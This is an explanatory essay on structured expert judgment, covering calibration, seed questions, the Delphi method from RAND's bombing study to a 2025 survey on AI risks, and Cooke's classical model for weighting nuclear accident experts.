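# Structured expert judgment as a way to quantify risks without data, and its use for AI risks

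## What structured expert judgment is and when it is needed

Structured expert judgment is a family of procedures for eliciting probabilities from experts and combining them by fixed, documented rules, so that other people can review the result and repeat the work. Analysts use it when a decision depends on a quantity that nobody can look up or measure in time, such as the chance that a dam fails or the dose of a new chemical that would harm a person. The rules distinguish it from ordinary expert advice. If an agency simply asks three professors for their best guesses, nobody outside the agency can check how it chose the professors, worded the questions, or combined the answers.

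Much of the present method came from nuclear safety. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission documented its use of expert judgment and opened it to scientific review, and large differences between the experts came to light (Colson and Cooke 2018, *Expert Elicitation*). Other fields adopted the techniques. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens 2008) collects 45 panels with 521 experts, on subjects including volcanoes, space debris and the operational risks of banks.

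### Risks without a frequency record

Most everyday risks can be estimated without an expert panel. An insurer, for example, can find out how often houses burn down by counting fires. But major accidents happen too rarely for past statistics to be a good guide, as Rae and Alexander (2017) point out in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*.

A short record without accidents gives little information about how rare accidents are, as nuclear power illustrates. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the median probability of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). *Science and Its Limits*, an essay on regulation from the years after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, compares that estimate with the record of the world's light-water reactors, which had run for about 1,500 reactor-years since the accident without another melt. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000,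 the chance of no melts in that time would be about 22% (e^−1.5), so the record is weak evidence against a rate that high. The chance would be 93% if the true rate were 1 in 20,000 and 99% if it were 1 in 200,000, so the record gives almost no help in choosing between these two rates, although one is ten times the other.

By the same arithmetic, ruling out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence takes about 3/p reactor-years without an accident. For a rate of 1 in 20,000, that is 60,000 reactor-years, or 120 years with 500 reactors running. The reactors would also have to stay much the same throughout, which they don't. The core melt at Three Mile Island came after only 700 light-water reactor-years, and part of the explanation offered afterwards was that the plant differed from those in the 1975 study.

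Some risks leave no usable data because the effect is too small. According to the same essay, an experimenter would need many millions of mice to measure how many mutations 100 millirems of radiation cause, and would still have to extrapolate from mice to people.

### Probability as a degree of belief

When frequencies cannot be counted, a probability can still express how strongly a person believes a statement, given what that person knows. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, traces this idea of subjective probability back at least to Frank Ramsey in 1926, with important later work by Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.2 is as confident that it will happen as that they would draw the one red ball from a bag of five. The event need not be repeatable, and two experts can give it different probabilities without either making an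 error, because they know different things or weigh the same evidence differently.

On this view, it makes little sense to complain that nobody knows the true probabilities. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a 2024 paper on ice sheets and sea level, states that "there is nothing to not know", only uncertainty to quantify. The essay on nuclear regulation, by contrast, treats the probability of a rare accident as itself highly uncertain. The two positions can be reconciled. The rate at which a type of reactor suffers core melts is a fact about reactors, and an expert's subjective probabilities describe how unsure the expert is of that rate. Expert panels produce this sort of statement about a frequency. For example, Norman Rasmussen, who led the 1975 study, thought that its figure might be wrong by about a factor of ten, so that the rate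 could be as high as 1 in 2,000 or as low as 1 in 200,000.

### Quantiles, calibration and overconfidence

Panels usually ask for such beliefs as quantiles. A quantile is a value below which the expert places a stated share of probability. Cooke (2006), in *Expert Judgment*, reproduces a question from an air pollution study. In London in 2000, the weekly average of PM10 (airborne particles up to ten micrometres across) was 18.4 micrograms per cubic metre, and in the worst week it was 33.4. What was the ratio of non-accidental deaths in that worst week to those in an average week?

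As an invented example, suppose an expert gives 0.95 as the 5% quantile, 1.04 as the 50% quantile and 1.20 as the 95% quantile. The expert then thinks the true ratio is equally likely to be above or below 1.04, with a 5% chance that it is below 0.95, a 5% chance that it is above 1.20 and a 90% chance that it is in between.

A true ratio of 1.25 would not show that this expert was wrong, because the answer allowed for it. It takes a series of answers to show that. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often things turn out true. In an example from Wright and colleagues, it should rain on 70% of the days for which a weather forecaster states a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, an expert who gives 90% ranges for ten quantities should expect about one true value to fall outside its range. Colson and Cooke calculate that if the expert's probabilities are sound, the chance of three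 or more misses in ten is 7%, of four or more 1%, and of five or more 0.2%. Bad luck could therefore explain three misses, but almost certainly not five.

Useful expert estimates are both well calibrated and precise. An expert who says that between 3% and 90% of a population has been exposed to a hazard will rarely be wrong, but a range of 5% to 10% is far more useful to a decision maker, provided that such ranges contain the true value as often as the expert implies.

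Experts are overconfident when their ranges are too narrow, so that too many true values fall outside them. O'Hagan cites studies in which perhaps as few as 65% of people's 95% ranges contained the true value. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports that, early in the pandemic, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside experts' 75% ranges. Laypeople did worse. Deaths and infections were higher than most of the experts predicted, whereas the 2014 Ebola outbreak was milder than experts predicted. The common fault was therefore that ranges were too narrow, rather than that experts were consistently optimistic or pessimistic.

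Cooke calls it a misconception that experts are always overconfident, and cites as counterexamples panels on property returns and on the opening price of the Amsterdam stock index. Some of the evidence for overconfidence may also be weaker than it looks. O'Hagan suggests that researchers may choose quiz questions because the answers are surprising, in which case a reasonable range will miss the true answer more often than it should.

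O'Hagan also worries that experts may not take the probabilities literally when they give 5% and 95% quantiles. In a small experiment, people on a training course considered a drive to Heathrow airport that normally takes 33 minutes. Some first gave a time that they were 95% confident of beating, others a time that they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups said about 90 minutes on average. If experts treat "95%" as "very likely", their outer quantiles are less precise than they look. O'Hagan prefers to ask for quartiles, which divide the range into four equally likely parts. But the estimated probabilities of extreme outcomes, including disasters, then depend heavily on the curve that the analyst fits to the quartiles.

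### Target questions and seed questions

To check calibration, an analyst needs questions with known answers, but the questions that prompt a study have no known answers. Cooke therefore asks the same experts both kinds of question. Target questions are the ones the study needs answered, and nobody can look up or measure their answers. Seed questions come from the experts' own field, and the analyst knows the true answers, or soon will, while the experts do not.

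The London question was a seed question. The target in that study was long-term mortality from fine particles. Cooke's slides also give animal responses to a dose as seeds when the target is human responses, and tracer experiments close to a pollutant's source as seeds when the target is its spread far away.

Colson and Cooke describe a 2012 study by Rothlisberger and colleagues that shows how much seed questions can differ from target questions. Nine experts estimated the damage from species that ships had carried into the Great Lakes. The 13 seed questions were about figures for 2006, such as the weight of fish that commercial boats landed, and official reports later supplied the values. The experts also answered 41 target questions, including what such figures would have been if the St. Lawrence Seaway had never opened to ships, which no one can observe.

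Good seed questions are hard to write. General-knowledge questions do not work, because experts are no better than other people at estimating, for example, the population of Venice, and their scores on such questions do not predict how well they judge matters in their own field. Bolger and Rowe, as reported by Rae and Alexander, object that seed questions mainly test skill at stating probabilities, so someone who knows little about the subject may outscore a specialist. Cooke replies that the scores are meant to identify good calibration, and he sees no reason why it would not carry over to the target questions. The dispute is unsettled because the answers to target questions rarely become known.

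### From many answers to one

Each expert on a panel gives a separate probability distribution, but most decisions need a single one. The experts can meet, compare their reasons and agree on a distribution, or an analyst can combine their separate answers with a formula. The simplest formula is an average. If one expert gives a levee a 10% chance of failing and another gives it 30%, the average with equal weights is 20%. Giving the first expert a weight of three quarters and the second a weight of one quarter yields 15%. In Cooke's "classical model", such weights come from the experts' scores on seed questions. In the Delphi method, experts give anonymous estimates over repeated rounds with feedback from the group, and a formula combines the final estimates.

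Discussion lets experts pool their evidence, but junior members may defer to senior ones, and a forceful speaker may sway the group. The wish to agree can also produce a distribution more confident than the evidence allows. Combining separate answers with a formula avoids these problems, but the experts don't hear each other's reasons. It may also produce an average that no member of the panel believes, so O'Hagan asks, "Whose probability distribution is this?" In the SHELF protocol, which O'Hagan helped develop, a facilitator has the experts discuss their first answers and then agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after listening to them. The resulting distribution represents, at least notionally, that observer's beliefs.

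### What a study can aim at

Cooke and Goossens offer another explanation, that the distribution can represent a group because the group agreed beforehand on how to produce it. They call this rational consensus and distinguish it from two other aims a study may have.

A census surveys the spread of views in an expert community, and may weight experts by how typical their views are. US guidance on earthquake hazards, which Cooke and Goossens quote, allows an analyst to give a lone dissenter on a panel of five a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5 if that better represents the whole community. Political consensus aims to represent the interests of stakeholder groups. The organisers typically include equal numbers of experts from each group and weight them equally, so that each group has equal influence on the result.

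In rational consensus, the parties commit to a method before they know its result. They do not have to adopt the result as a personal belief, but a party that wants to withdraw afterwards must show that the method violated a necessary condition of scientific work. The goal is not to make the experts agree on the substance. Such agreement should come from scientific research, and a panel is useful only while research has not yet produced it.

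Cooke and Goossens set four conditions for the method:

- Open data. Reviewers can inspect all data and tools and can reproduce the results. This includes the experts' names, although published studies do not link names to particular answers.
- Empirical control. The analyst subjects the experts' numbers to a quality check against measured values.
- Neutrality. The method encourages experts to state their true opinions and does not bias the result.
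- Fairness. Nobody prejudges the experts before processing their answers.

Cooke and Goossens defend requiring empirical control, even for beliefs about something unmeasured, by asking which problems call for expert judgment. Nobody consults a panel about the speed of light in a vacuum, because physicists have measured it and every expert would give the same answer. A panel also shouldn't be consulted about the wishes of a god, because there are no experts in the relevant sense. Expert judgment suits the cases in between, where theories and measurements are relevant to the question but nobody can measure the quantity itself in practice. Their example is the toxicity of a substance for humans. Experimenters could measure it in principle but don't, because doing so would be unethical, though they have measured toxicity in other species.

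It follows, on their account, that any problem fit for expert judgment comes with related measurements that the analyst can turn into seed questions. If suitable seed questions cannot be found, rational consensus is not feasible, and the study must fall back on a census, which describes the range of opinion, or a political consensus, which describes a balance of interests. The resulting numbers may still be useful, but there is no evidence that the experts' ranges contain the true values as often as they should.

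Existing data may not be "suitable". For example, people may not agree that skill at predicting animal data carries over to humans. The client has to make that judgment, and Colson and Cooke warn that reviewers who doubt the link will also reject the weights. On some subjects, measurements are plentiful but no one can make good predictions. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan, 2014) distinguishes topics on which experts have a basis for predictive judgments from topics on which they do not. Colson and Cooke, citing Morgan, add that such expertise may be missing where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. Rae and Alexander are stricter, and find special standing for expert judgment plausible only where the causal mechanisms are local and well understood.

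Not everyone requires seed questions. O'Hagan regards elicitation under SHELF as scientific without them because it uses trained experts, a written record and steps to counter known biases. These measures are worth taking, but a client cannot learn from them how often this particular panel's ranges contain the true value.

This matters especially for AI risks because, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the catastrophes have not occurred and near misses are poorly documented. Nobody can check the estimates against outcomes, so by Cooke and Goossens's rule their credibility depends on whether someone can write seed questions close enough to the risk. Without such questions, a panel's probability of an AI disaster shows only what the chosen experts believe.

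## The Delphi method, from RAND in 1951 to a survey on AI risks in 2025

The Delphi method doesn't use seed questions. Experts give anonymous estimates in rounds, and between rounds an organiser tells them how the group answered so that they can reconsider. Their answers usually converge, but it is harder to tell whether they become more accurate, because most Delphi studies concern questions whose answers nobody knows.

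### The bombing question

The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an experiment that RAND had kept secret for about ten years. Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output by a set amount. They answered a series of questionnaires, and between rounds the organisers gave them selected information about the group's opinions.

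heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, an article on RAND's history, lists the panel as four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ran from 50 bombs to 5,000, so the highest was 100 times the lowest. By the end they ran from 167 to 360, a factor of just over two.

No such attack took place, so nobody knows whether the right number lay in that range. The range runs from the lowest to the highest of the seven experts' best guesses, so it doesn't measure how uncertain each expert was. All seven may have thought that the true number could easily be 100 or 1,000.

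The armed services, however, disagreed about the report. According to heise online, the Air Force, which had long-range bombers, welcomed it, while the Navy rejected it. Cooke and Goossens's rule that the parties should accept a method before they see its result guards against such reactions.

### What each feature is for

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires. Each expert first gives an estimate in private. The organiser sends out the median and quartiles of these estimates with the second questionnaire. If seven experts answered 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 90 and 400, the median is 40 and the quartiles are 20 and 90, so the organiser invites the experts who said 10 and 400 to defend or reconsider their answers. In later rounds the others can read those reasons and respond. The median of the last round becomes the group's answer.

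In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) explains the features as remedies for the faults of committees. Anonymity removes the advantage of forceful speakers, and Dalkey saw "very little correlation between pressure of speech and knowledge". Committees also spend much of their time on the interests of the group and its members. Dalkey calls this noise, and an organiser who controls the feedback can leave it out.

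Committees also pressure their members to conform. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, people gave plainly wrong answers because everyone else in the room had done so. A Delphi group never has to agree, because the organiser takes the median of all the members' final answers.

The rounds give experts a chance to use the feedback. Simply repeating the questions seems to do little to improve the answers. When one group at RAND answered the same 20 questions again a day later without feedback, 9 of its median answers improved, 9 got worse and 2 stayed the same.

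The Delphi method still leaves some pressure to conform, because an expert who sees the group's median may move towards it without having learned anything about the question.

### RAND's tests on questions with known answers

RAND ran a series of experiments in 1968 to test whether the rounds improve accuracy. The subjects were paid university students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, in groups of 11 to 30. They estimated figures from almanacs, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965 or suicides in the United States in 1967. The students did not know the answers but knew enough to make an informed guess. Their first answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000.

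Between rounds, the students saw the median and quartiles of the group's answers. The answers converged, as they do in most Delphi studies. Of the 220 questions for which Dalkey reports the change, the median moved closer to the truth in the second round on 89 (40%), moved away from it on 51 (23%) and stayed the same on 80. Chance is unlikely to explain why more answers improved than got worse, but most did not improve.

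The evidence that Delphi beats a meeting was weaker. In one experiment, groups of five answered some questions by anonymous questionnaire and others by structured discussion. The questionnaire was more accurate on 13 questions and discussion on 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, feedback improved 8 of 20 median answers and worsened 4. Discussion in groups of two or three then improved 9 and worsened 8. These results suggest that discussion added little, but they don't show that it did harm.

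#### Why convergence is not enough

In the example with seven estimates, suppose everyone moves halfway towards the median of 40. The estimates become 25, 30, 35, 40, 50, 65 and 220. The highest is now about 9 times the lowest instead of 40 times, so the group looks far more united. But the median is still 40, because nobody crossed it, so the group's answer is only as accurate as it was before.

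In the experiments some people did cross it, and Dalkey looked for the reason. Students who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed them, so when the less accurate students moved towards the group, the group's average moved towards the more accurate answers. Dalkey also found an effect he could not explain. Among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed their answers more, as if the feedback had prompted them to use knowledge they had left out the first time. He compares the two influences to physical forces, and the "pull of the median" was much stronger than the pull of the true answer.

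In the first round, when the students answered independently, the average error rose roughly in proportion to the standard deviation of the answers, so a wide spread was a useful sign of error. After feedback, the spread shrank much more than the error did, so the same amount of agreement went with a larger error than before. Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence has occurred". The first-round spread is therefore a better guide to the quality of the answer than the final spread, but a Delphi report that gives only final figures omits it.

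Even the first spread understates the uncertainty. In two experiments, the students gave three quartiles for each quantity instead of a single number. RAND turned these into probability distributions and added them up, and the results were on average three times as wide as the spread of single estimates. If something similar was true of the bombing panel, the real uncertainty was much wider than 167 to 360.

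Two other results cast doubt on common practice. Asking students for their reasons and sharing these with the group did not make it more accurate. In every test, the subgroup of students who rated themselves as more competent on a question did no better than the whole group. However, the group's errors were smaller on questions where its average self-rating was higher.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to experts. The students brought no specialist evidence, and sharing opinions may help less than sharing facts. Dalkey thought the most important factor was probably how much the members knew, which the experiments could not control.

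### Two later verdicts

In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) judged Delphi by the standards that psychologists apply to tests and experiments, and called it unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He objected that studies chose their "experts" unsystematically, and that lay people's opinions were often indistinguishable from the experts'. He also suspected that the feedback manipulated people into agreement. He wanted more rigorous questionnaires to replace Delphi, except as an informal source of ideas.

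This verdict seems too harsh for almanac questions, because RAND had shown a modest gain in accuracy on them. But RAND's evidence did not cover the kinds of questions organisations were by then using Delphi to answer, such as when a technology would arrive or which policy to adopt. For those, the only visible result was that the answers converged, and Sackman was right that convergence does not show that answers are correct.

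By the end of the century, more experiments had used questions with checkable answers. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, counted studies that compared Delphi with other ways of using a group. Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of independent answers in 12 studies and less accurate in 2, with 2 ties. It was more accurate than ordinary meetings in 5 studies and less accurate in 1, with 2 ties. They found no consistent evidence that Delphi did better than other structured procedures, which now include the IDEA protocol, in which experts discuss their answers between two private rounds.

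These comparisons suggest that estimates usually become somewhat more accurate as a Delphi panel converges. However, counting the comparisons that favoured Delphi does not show how large the gain is, and Rowe and Wright warned that the typical laboratory version differed from the original idea in important ways, including the panellists' expertise and the feedback they received. None of the comparisons tests whether a panel's probabilities are calibrated, and a group can improve its best guess between rounds and still be badly overconfident.

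### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

In late 2025 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland used the Delphi method on AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts rated how severe the harm from each of 24 risks would be over five years. They also judged which groups and industries are most vulnerable and who is responsible for acting.

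#### Who took part

The team invited experts from an existing database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached people through professional networks, and let others volunteer through a public form. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people invited from the database or on a colleague's nomination, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Among participants who gave a region, 79% were from Europe or North America. Among those who named an employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at companies developing the most advanced AI.

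Experts rated only the risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about, except when naming their top concerns. The number of raters per risk therefore ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This rule makes sense if self-declared experts judge their own subject better than others would. RAND's results with students did not support that assumption, although they are weak evidence about professionals. Saeri and colleagues also caution that people may be especially worried about the risks they work on.

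#### What the experts estimated

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. This improves on the bombing study because each expert stated a whole distribution instead of a best guess. One expert on discrimination by AI systems, for example, put 70 points on substantial harm, 30 on severe harm and none on catastrophic harm.

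The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible and cost-effective efforts. The team deliberately kept this description short, and accepts that experts probably imagined different policies.

Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or damage on a comparable scale in any of eight other areas, including infrastructure, democracy and privacy. These thresholds are far from equal. A loss of $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of the world's yearly economic output, and equating it with a million deaths values each death at $100,000. The catastrophic level for privacy is "Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy", which no statistic could confirm.

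The financial threshold was hard to apply. The description next to the $100 billion figure reads "Economic collapse to global economic collapse", which suggests something much worse than a loss of that size. The threshold had been $10 billion until people testing the survey pointed out that some risks already cause more damage than that each year. Raising it left a gap between $10 billion, where severe harm still ended, and $100 billion.

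The period mattered too. One participant thought that it would be hard to keep the harm from discrimination by AI below $20 billion a year. Over five years, that adds up to $100 billion, which is catastrophic on this scale, but an expert considering only one year would have put the $20 billion in the gap. Another participant asked whether to count all the harm or only the difference from a world without AI. Two experts with identical expectations could therefore give different probabilities, and further rounds would help only if the comments cleared up the misunderstanding.

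#### The three rounds

The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. After giving their first ratings, experts saw histograms of the group's answers and other participants' anonymous comments, and could then revise their ratings. Saeri and colleagues reproduce an example of this feedback, in which an AI-generated summary appears above the full list of comments. The form already contained each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

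The published results give only the final distributions, not how far the answers moved between rounds, so they don't show whether feedback changed anyone's mind or whether the experts agreed from the start. For vulnerability and responsibility, the team required at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and a majority to be on the median itself. It set no such test for severity because it considered a threshold unsuitable for whole distributions. On severity, the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, the part of the answer that has attracted the most attention.

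#### The main figures

Under business as usual, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it was above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
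|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The other two risks above 10% with mitigations were environmental harm, at 12%, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%.

Saeri and colleagues calculated the confidence intervals by resampling the experts' answers, so the intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. They don't measure whether such experts tend to be right. A panel of ten thousand people who all shared the same error would have a very narrow interval around a wrong average.

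### Can the 18 risks be combined?

A reader who sees 18 risks with a 10% chance each may wonder how likely it is that at least one of them ends in catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of escaping all 18 would be 0.9 multiplied by itself 18 times:

P(at least one) = 1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85

An 85% chance of catastrophe within five years is a much stronger claim than any single estimate in the survey. Mitigations would barely lower it, since the same calculation still gives about 80% with the five highest risks at 11% or 12% and the other 19 at 5%.

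Nobody asked the experts whether they believed this. Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that they did not assess the joint probability of catastrophic outcomes and that these outcomes are probably correlated. MIT's public website for the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, omits the warning.

#### Dependence between risks

If the risks aren't assumed to be independent, the 18 figures are compatible with a wide range of probabilities for at least one catastrophe. If each risk has a 10% chance, the probability could be as low as 10%, when the same circumstances would trigger all 18 catastrophes or none. It could also be as high as 100%, when the catastrophes coincide so rarely that at least one is certain, or anywhere in between. With the actual averages, the lower limit is 21.5%, because at least one catastrophe can't be less likely than a catastrophe from dangerous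 capabilities alone.

It is more realistic to assume that the risks share a common cause. As an invented example, suppose there is a one in five chance that AI progress outruns every attempt to control it. If it does, each risk has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, and otherwise a 2.5% chance. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025), but the probability of at least one catastrophe is about 49% instead of 85%, because the catastrophes tend to happen together.

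Dependence between the risks does not change the expected number that end in catastrophe, which is 1.8 for 18 risks at 10% each. An expert who accepts all 18 figures but finds 1.8 too high has contradicted themselves.

#### Overlapping definitions

The same disaster can count under several of the 24 risks, so the 1.8 need not be separate events. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI system that helps to make a biological weapon, which plausibly counts under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Two other risks on the list, competitive dynamics and governance failure, are conditions that make disasters more likely. If developers in a race released an unsafe system that helped terrorists start a pandemic, an expert could reasonably count the pandemic under all four risks.

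The team chose these 24 categories partly because their designers meant them to be mutually exclusive. That works for sorting documents, where a coder can put each described risk in the category that fits best. Experts estimating probabilities had no instruction to count an event that fits several categories under only one of them. If the 18 risks overlapped so much that they amounted to only six distinct and independent kinds of catastrophe, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 47%.

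#### Averages over different people

The figures are also averages, which can hide deep disagreement. Suppose half the panel gives each of the 18 risks a 1% chance and the other half gives each 19%, for an average of 10%. If the risks are independent, the first half should put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 17% and the second half at 98%. Those two figures average 57%, well below the 85% calculated from the average of 10% per risk. Disagreement between experts has the same effect as a common cause, because the risks are either all fairly high or all low depending on who is right.

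In this survey, the averages for different risks also come from different, partly overlapping groups of people, and perhaps no participant would accept all 18 figures. The calculation therefore cannot show that any expert was incoherent, and it gives no usable estimate of the total risk. The organisers could have obtained such an estimate by asking every expert for the probability that at least one catastrophe occurs. Comparing each expert's answer with their separate figures would also have tested their coherence, without seed questions.

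Assuming more correlation between the risks can make the figures more believable, but it also makes five years without a catastrophe weaker evidence against them. The probability that none of the 18 catastrophes happens by the end of 2030 is 15% if the risks are independent, 51% in the common-cause example, and 90% if either all of them happen or none do.

### What the survey can be used for

The survey can achieve only one of the three aims that Cooke and Goossens distinguish, a census. It had no seed questions, which rules out rational consensus, and the team did not seek the balance of interested parties that a political consensus needs. Even the census is imperfect, because nobody knows the full population of AI risk experts and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than those who don't.

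Saeri and colleagues largely agree. They wanted to help decision makers prioritize risks, and they write that the probabilities "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They chose specialists because they thought generalist forecasters would lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They concede that specialists may be less well calibrated, and cite research in which domain experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records did. They also note that they did not ask which measures would work or what these would cost.

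Elsewhere, the paper argues that much stronger action is necessary. Citing guidelines for dams, it says many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Such limits are meant for estimates of how likely a failure is. If the 10% only summarizes the panel's beliefs, exceeding the limit shows that the panel is alarmed, which may be a good reason to investigate but is not the same as finding a dam unsafe. The case for action could still be strong at 1%, but the survey cannot establish whether 1% or 10% is more accurate.

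Setting priorities depends less on the absolute level of the probabilities, since a panel that exaggerates every risk by the same factor still ranks them correctly. But the average severity scores of the top five risks lie between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, too close to rank. Each risk also had its own set of raters, so one risk may have scored higher than another because it is more serious or because the specialists who rated it were more worried.

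One question avoided the second problem because all the experts saw the full list of 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked only twentieth by severity.

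## Nuclear accident panels and Cooke's classical model

RAND's bombing panel and the 2025 survey on AI risks gave readers no way to check how far to trust their numbers. In the 1990s, a group of nuclear safety researchers tried to provide such a check by asking their experts seed questions. They scored the experts with the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology. It is now the best-known method of performance weighting, which gives experts influence in proportion to their scores. The nuclear panels include some of the model's clearest successes and its worst early failure.

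### How reactor studies came to depend on experts

Analysts can't estimate the probability of a core melt by counting past ones, because there have been too few. They instead break an accident down into smaller events, such as a pump failing to start, and combine the probabilities of those events. Good records often don't exist even for these smaller events. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400, filled many of the gaps with experts' estimates. It published the experts' answers, which differed widely, but how it turned them into probability distributions is less clear. In the interview *Building on Foundations* (2021), Cooke calls that step "rather inscrutable".

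In the next generation of studies, analysts recorded each expert's reasons and weighted them all equally. NUREG-1150, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 assessment of severe accidents at five power plants, was one of these studies, and later projects built on its procedure for interviewing experts. Readers could now trace a number to the experts who supplied it and their reasons, but still had no evidence of how well those experts judged their own uncertainty.

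By 1990 the US commission and the European Commission each had a computer program, MACCS and COSYMA respectively, to estimate the harm after a reactor releases radioactive material. Such programs model how the material drifts downwind, settles on the ground, enters food and irradiates people. Many inputs, such as how fast particles settle on grass, are uncertain. According to *Expert judgement for a probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis* (Goossens, Harper and colleagues, 2000), the developers of earlier versions had mostly chosen the probability distributions for these inputs themselves. In 1991 the two commissions started a joint project to obtain the distributions from specialists in each field.

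Between 1993 and 1996, eight joint panels dealt with 1,920 questions. At a first meeting, the experts learned how to state quantiles and went through the questions with project staff, who reworded them where necessary. They then had six to ten weeks to prepare, using any models and data they liked. Most panels met again to compare approaches without revealing their numbers, so nobody could drift towards the group's median as Dalkey's students had. Finally, each expert gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles in a private interview with two members of staff, one experienced in probability and one in the subject. Each expert also explained these quantiles in writing.

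### Questions about things someone could measure

*Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999), the manual that came out of the project, gives two rules for writing questions. Analysts should ask about quantities that someone could observe, at least in principle, and should phrase the questions in the terms experts think in. Many inputs to the accident programs meet neither requirement.

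Take the sideways spread of a radioactive plume. The programs calculate it at a distance x downwind as

σ(x) = a · x^b

This formula is empirical, not derived from physical law. Modellers choose a and b to fit tracer experiments, in which researchers release a substance and measure where it goes. An expert with years of experience in such experiments knows how wide plumes get, but can hardly have an intuition for a, whose unit is metres to the power 1 − b. The project therefore asked experts for the spread at several distances and calculated a and b from their answers.

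Calculating a and b is easy when the spread at each distance is a single value. For example, if a plume had a spread of 80 metres at 1 kilometre and 500 metres at 10 kilometres, b would be about 0.80 and a about 0.33. The calculation is hard with the panel's distributions, because the analyst has to find a joint distribution of a and b that, put through the formula, reproduces them as closely as possible. Cooke and Goossens call this probabilistic inversion, and the project had to develop new techniques for it.

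Soil posed the same problem. The model divides the ground into five layers, and its inputs are the fractions of radioactive material that move from one layer to another in a short time, which nobody can measure directly. Cooke and Goossens recall in their 2008 paper that even the institutes that maintained such models could not supply anyone who could state their uncertainty about these fractions. The experts instead estimated how long half of the material in the top centimetre would take to pass below each layer.

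Experts who are asked about observable quantities also don't have to accept the model. A specialist who thinks the plume formula is wrong can still estimate how wide a plume will be, and the estimate stays useful if a better formula replaces the old one.

The rule applies to probabilities too. In the guide's example, the analyst describes a million pumps of a certain type and power, and asks how many would fail within 1,000 hours of continuous service. Someone could in principle run that test, and an expert can give quantiles for the result. The analyst should not ask, "How uncertain are you about the probability that a pump fails?", because "probability" could mean either a frequency or a degree of belief.

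The question must also make clear which circumstances the expert should take as given. One of the guide's examples specifies how much of the sky is cloudy, and an expert objects that high and low clouds have very different effects. The analyst replies that the type of cloud is unknown, so the expert's range has to allow for both. Without such instructions, as in parts of the 2025 survey, experts may disagree only because they read the question differently. Cooke and Goossens call this ambiguity, which only better wording reduces, and distinguish it from uncertainty, which more research reduces.

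### The calibration score

An expert's three quantiles divide the possible values into four intervals. If the quantiles are sound, the true value has a 5% chance of lying below the lowest one, a 45% chance of lying between the lowest and the median, and so on. Over many questions, the shares of true values in the four intervals should be close to

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

After the interview, the analyst takes the N seed questions and works out the actual shares, s₁ to s₄. The following statistic measures how far they are from the expected shares:

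T = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The sum runs over the four intervals, and an empty interval adds nothing. T is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they diverge. If an expert's quantiles are sound and the seed questions are independent, T approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value, which is the probability that an expert with sound quantiles would get a T at least this large by chance.

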